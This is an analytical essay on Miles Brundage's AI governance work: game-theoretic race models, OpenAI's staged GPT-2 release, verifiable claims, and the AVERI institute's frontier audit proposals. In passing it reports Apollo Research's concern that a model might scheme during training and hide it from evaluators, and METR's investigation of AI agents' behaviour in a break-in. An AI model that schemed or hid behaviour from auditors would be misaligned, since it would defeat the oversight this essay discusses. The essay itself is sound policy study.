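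The first difficulty was choosing a rule for how sharing changes each developer's capabilities. Suppose that one developer has capabilities of 10 and another has 20, and both share everything. Adding the numbers would give each developer 30, but the two probably know many of the same things already, and the weaker one may lack the hardware to use what it learns. Brundage therefore programmed several rules. The table applies three of them to this pair, using illustrative fractions in the last two rows.

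| Sharing rule | Weaker developer | Stronger developer | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Both rise to the leader's level | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both rise to the sum | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Each gains half of the other's capabilities | 20 | 25 | 0.06 |
| The weaker gains a tenth of the other's, the stronger gains all | 12 | 30 | 0.21 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and zero means perfect equality. For two developers it equals the gap between them divided by twice their total, so the starting value is 10 divided by 60. Depending on the rule, openness can remove the gap, narrow it or widen it. The coefficient is zero whether both developers have 20 or both have 30, and it does not reflect whether either of them is malicious. Brundage plotted the developers' values alongside their capabilities, but he still had no agreed measure of a good outcome.

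Every further choice about the model added uncertainty, including how fast research advanced and how capabilities were distributed at the start, and Brundage had no data to settle these choices. Capabilities in the model often rose implausibly fast, and at one stage a coding error credited developers twice for research they had shared. He never finished the model and drew no policy conclusions from it.

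Brundage still thought the failure was useful because it raised questions he hadn't seen anyone ask, such as how much a weaker developer can absorb from a stronger one. That is fair, although a careful list of assumptions would have raised many of the same questions with less programming. He also tested the model to some extent with many different settings, but this couldn't fix it. Such testing shows which conclusions hold across a range of assumptions, but that helps only if the range is realistic.

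### The Stag Hunt

Brundage's other modelling project addressed an objection to responsible innovation. De Hoop, Pols and Romijn, in *Limits to responsible innovation*, studied a biofuel project in Hassan, South India, and found serious barriers to innovating according to the approach's values. They warned that if its supporters ignored such limits, the approach could become a tool for "greenwashing". Brundage took up their point that it struggles with "diverging and even contradicting interests". He turned to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He searched the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* for the term and found nothing.

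Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had already modelled a race to build AI, in which competitors cut back on safety to get ahead. Brundage read their model as a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. He proposed the Stag Hunt as an alternative, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares catches nothing.

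In this example, two countries can each cooperate by developing AI cautiously or defect by rushing. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the first country.

| | Second country cooperates | Second country defects |
|---|---|---|
| First country cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| First country defects | 3 | 2 |

If the second country cooperates with probability *p*, the first can expect 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from defecting. Cooperating is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two thirds. A country that thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should therefore defect.

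Swapping the 4 and the 3 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is now worth 2*p* + 2, which is always more than the 3*p* from cooperating, so no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile in a single round. In a Stag Hunt, countries can reach the better outcome by reassuring each other.

Brundage mistakenly writes that cooperation "is predicted to occur" when the payoffs are ordered as in the first example, with joint cooperation best, then defecting on a cooperator, then joint defection, and cooperating alone worst. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt, in which joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, outcomes from which neither side gains by changing course alone. The payoffs alone don't determine which one the countries will reach. Brundage himself writes shortly afterwards that the Stag Hunt gives no crisp prediction because it can have several equilibria.

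Brundage pointed out several facts that bear on whether AI development resembles a Stag Hunt: many countries can use the same software at once, they could develop some of it jointly, and they will have repeated chances to respond to one another. The answer also depends heavily on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. If a country can defend itself with slightly older technology, falling behind does it little harm. If the leader can disable everyone else's defences, defecting becomes more attractive and cooperating alone more dangerous, and the game may turn into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Brundage called his analysis partial and suggestive. His evidence that it helped anyone was anecdotal, and he quoted one researcher who had not thought to ask which game AI development resembled.

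The Stag Hunt addresses only part of de Hoop and colleagues' objection. Both sides in this game prefer joint cooperation to any other outcome, so their problem is a lack of trust. A company that automates a job and the worker who loses it would want different outcomes even if they trusted each other. The game also includes only countries or developers as players, not the people their systems affect.

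### Five ways to make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) extended the analysis to companies. All three worked at OpenAI, one of the competitors. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so companies could cooperate and still compete over products. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish companies for unsafe products. The three expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

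They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: joint cooperation is worth more.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates alone.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by defecting on one that cooperates.
- Shared downside: joint defection is worth less.

The first factor raises *p* in the example above, and the others change the payoffs. Raising the 4 to 5, raising the 0 to 1, lowering the 3 to 2 or lowering the joint-defection payoff from 2 to 1 would each reduce the trust needed from two thirds to one half. A fine for neglecting safety, for instance, lowers both payoffs for defecting. The authors note that when cooperation creates more value overall but leaves one side worse off, the winners may be able to compensate the loser. Compensation comes closer to answering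 de Hoop and colleagues, as long as the losers are included in the negotiations and can bargain.

Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. The record of other industries suggests that the last two need outside enforcement. Observers generally consider the American nuclear industry's system of inspecting its own plants more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

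They acknowledged their simplifications. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although companies that enter a market later often do better. Real companies can also cooperate to different degrees, or neglect safety without realising it. The most important assumption for trust is that each company understands what the others are doing. In practice, a company may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping its promises, which leaves it little reason to risk cooperating alone.

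## From the GPT-2 release to independent audits, 2019 to 2026

While Brundage was studying how AI companies might cooperate, his employer, OpenAI, was deciding whether to publish GPT-2. He took part in that decision and then helped write *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which describes what the company did and learned. Most of the evidence about the episode therefore comes from people explaining their own decision.

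### Four models in nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the network. The larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. OpenAI feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so at first it released only the smallest.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
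|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger models, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a stronger detector |

Staged release lets a developer study each version before publishing a more powerful one. OpenAI also wanted to give researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become a little more sceptical of what it reads.

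Between releases, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups. At Cornell University, researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write the rest, and asked people whether the result was credible. People found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest models, the rate was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking found the largest model only slightly better than the next one down, which suggested that the last release was a smaller step than the one before. Many participants noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

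A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned to produce text reflecting each ideology. Researchers in Oregon studied bias, and others in Texas studied how well software could detect the model's text. OpenAI's simple detector was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% accurate on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector was about 95% accurate.

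OpenAI also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found talk of misuse but no sign that anyone had the skill or plans to carry it out, though it couldn't observe state-backed groups. In November it released the largest model, and a public website was running it within an hour.

Much of this practice resembles computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw often tells the manufacturer first and publishes the details once it is fixed. The GPT-2 team delayed publication for a similar reason, and it sorted possible attackers by skill and resources, as security analysts do. Unlike a software flaw, however, readers' tendency to explain away errors can't be fixed with a patch. The team also looked to genomics for ways to share models with trusted researchers.

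The release also fits responsible innovation, because OpenAI anticipated misuse and consulted activists who work on online abuse. Brundage's dissertation presents GPT-2 as a case of anticipating uses in order to publish responsibly. But Solaiman and colleagues cite neither Guston nor Stilgoe among their 82 references, and don't present staged release as responsible innovation or anticipatory governance. Brundage may have brought the approach to OpenAI without naming it, or he may have applied the label afterwards.

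It is also unclear how responsive the process was. The team found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and said the field urgently needed a principled way to do it. There was therefore no agreed test for deciding whether to release the larger models.

### Whether the caution was needless

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had overreacted. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused it on Twitter of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder to reproduce. Others saw a publicity move, since calling a model too dangerous to publish also advertises how good it is.

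Solaiman and colleagues report some facts that support the critics. They attribute early forum talk of misuse to media coverage of GPT-2, and that talk had declined by mid-May. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that others could, three months before OpenAI released its largest. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers.

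Another objection was that defenders need the models too. Researchers who built GROVER, a similar system, argued that the best detector of fake text is the model that generates it. In OpenAI's tests, however, a detector built on a model that doesn't generate text outperformed one built on a GPT-2 model of equivalent size.

By November OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse. But the public had only the smaller models for most of that period, so this doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or was needless.

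OpenAI later adopted part of the criticism. In a March 2025 safety statement, it linked its handling of GPT-2 to an older view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, would arrive in one sudden leap. Under that view, it made sense to treat weak systems with outsized caution. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected on X that this rewrote history. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each step, the approach it now says it uses to deploy AI. He conceded that, in hindsight, publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but asked what evidence showed that beforehand. He also worried that the new account put the burden of proof on whoever urges caution.

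He was defending his own decision, but he is right that people should judge it by what OpenAI knew in February 2019, when it had no idea how soon other labs would publish something similar. His argument supports some delay, but it can't show that nine months was the right length.

Staged release remained in use, with mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release and a neutral board to choose who gets early access, because auditors might otherwise seem at risk of losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners shows why independence matters, since it required them to submit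 manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher and to obtain its written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it also decided what counted as a safety ground.

### From principles to claims

The cooperation paper had left open how companies could tell whether their rivals were keeping their promises. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) took up that question. The report had 59 authors and grew out of a workshop in April 2019, between the first two GPT-2 releases.

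More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by 2020. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a report Brundage co-wrote that year, treated these principles as a useful start, but they aren't binding, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows them. Critics accuse companies that depart from their principles of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to look responsible without behaving responsibly. The report compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions behind an airliner more than the manufacturer's publicity.

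"Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims" proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. For example, an auditor with access to a developer's servers could test the claim "We delete users' conversations within thirty days," which is more specific than the principle "We respect privacy." Verifiable claims address the complaint in Brundage's dissertation that AI principles were too abstract.

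The report describes ten mechanisms for checking claims, in three groups. Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives and make their conduct easier to see. They include third-party audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, bounties for discovering biases or safety flaws, and shared reports of AI incidents.

Software mechanisms provide evidence about particular systems. Audit trails record how people built and used a system, interpretability research helps explain its behaviour, and privacy-preserving techniques let developers train or run a system while exposing less personal data. For hardware, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends more secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academic computing so that researchers can test companies' claims.

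Most of these ideas came from outside responsible innovation. Red teams are routine in computer security, and Brundage and colleagues say they based several recommendations on that field. They take auditing from finance and air travel, and methods for linking evidence to claims from the engineering of safety-critical systems. They treat AI development as a "sociotechnical system", a combination of people and machines, much as Brundage had in his dissertation, but they cite the organisational scholar Eric Trist for the term. Their summary, introduction and discussion of auditing do not use the terms "responsible innovation" or "anticipatory governance", or mention Guston or Stilgoe.

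"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" gives the public a small role. Its examples of people who might want to check a claim are a user, a regulator, an academic and a competing developer. The report acknowledges that a company's trustworthiness may also depend on how far it involves affected communities in its decisions, but leaves that outside its scope. A company could therefore prove that it kept a promise without the people it affects having a say in what it promised. The report also acknowledges that verification isn't enough and that governments must still align companies' incentives with the public interest.

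### Leaving OpenAI

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, becoming head of policy research and then senior adviser on AGI readiness. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three related reasons for his departure in October 2024.

Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. The company was so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he couldn't write about everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped draft the company's own, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Finally, he had already given executives and the board much of his advice. He thought that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't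 ready either.

Brundage's first two reasons support a version of the ethics washing charge, though he did not accuse OpenAI of it. If a company reviews what its policy researchers publish, outsiders can't know what those researchers would otherwise have written. Fortune (2024) pointed to an earlier case, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner also co-wrote the 2020 report.

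OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called his departure another sign that OpenAI "as we knew it" was dead. That overstates the evidence, since the team's economists moved under the new chief economist and the others joined different teams. But the episode does show that management can disband an internal team whenever it chooses.

Brundage nonetheless argued that many people should work at OpenAI. Regulation left many decisions to the company's staff, so it mattered how careful they were and what the company's culture was like. His teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and led work on several of its first system cards, which document a model's risks and testing. He thought safety and security work was more likely than policy research to belong inside a company, and he accepted that by leaving he would lose access to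 some information about the newest systems.

If Brundage is right that the red teaming and system cards changed what OpenAI did, the simplest form of the ethics-washing charge is wrong. But this is his own account of work by teams he led, and even useful safety work can lend credibility to decisions that the people doing it would have opposed.

### AVERI's plan for audits

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. The non-profit think tank aims to make outside audits of the most advanced AI developers effective and universal. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI didn't intend to become an auditor,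 though it planned pilot projects.

AVERI's funders include the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, several individuals, and current and former employees of AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money. AVERI takes no cash from leading AI companies or their executives, but it accepts credits for using their models. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in audits because it insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with.

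*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Under the proposal, auditors would have deep, secure access to information that the public can't see. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

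Such an audit would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. It would cover the whole company, because a model can pass every test and still do harm if someone steals it or staff use it carelessly before release. Brundage made the same case for auditing organisations in an interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

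The 2026 paper divides a company into digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, which closely match the software, hardware and institutions of the 2020 report. But the 2020 report called for evidence about safety, security, fairness and privacy, whereas the 2026 paper's definition of a frontier audit mentions only safety and security.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess more of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.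 Kahn describes level 4, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, as good enough for an international treaty.

Brundage traces AVERI to the 2020 report and to his experience at OpenAI. He also wants an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Neither he nor the summary of the 2026 paper mentions responsible innovation, anticipatory governance, Guston or Stilgoe. But Brundage shares Guston's earlier wish for society to act while it still can. Other industries often adopted independent checks only after a disaster, and he told Kahn that he hoped to establish them for AI before one happened.

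The public has little role in the plan. According to the paper's introduction, the people most affected by AI have little ability to scrutinise or contest it, but under the plan experts would scrutinise it on their behalf. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit, and everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version.

### Doubts about auditors in 2026

AVERI tried a form of secure access in the summer of 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on safety questions without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights. Both sides approved the code in advance, and the model then answered the questions inside a protected computer that neither side could inspect. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

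The test showed that an outside evaluation is possible even when both sides keep information secret. It still required some trust in Google, because AVERI couldn't inspect all the code and Google's own services confirmed that the protected computer was running properly. The public learned about the method but nothing about the model, since the report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score.

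Auditors may also need earlier access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model might scheme during training and be hiding it by the time evaluators receive the finished version. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs.

Companies have accepted some outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside those companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

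METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside examiner can still depend on the company it examines. MINT Research reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse and used AI to help read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) notes that the investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise their usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute.

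Payment also threatens auditors' independence, because an auditor who needs a client's next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage has suggested that the industry pool its money, or that companies pay for auditors without choosing them. He and his colleagues also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. These measures address the right problem, but most need a government or the whole industry to adopt them.

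Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In response, AVERI proposes combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and withdrawing a finding once its assumptions no longer hold. This would stop people from relying on outdated audits, but it wouldn't provide better evaluation methods.

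Even an accurate audit may change nothing. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information that others must use to hold a company to account. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, also argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Brundage expects pressure from insurers, investors and business customers, who could refuse to deal with a company that lacks a good audit. But these groups will protect their own interests, which may differ from those of the people an AI system harms.

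Legislators have also begun to push for audits. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Illinois has already passed SB 315, which AVERI endorsed and the governor signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The law takes away these companies' freedom to refuse an audit, something Brundage could not do from inside OpenAI. But these are compliance audits, so they can be only as demanding as the rules and commitments that the auditors check.
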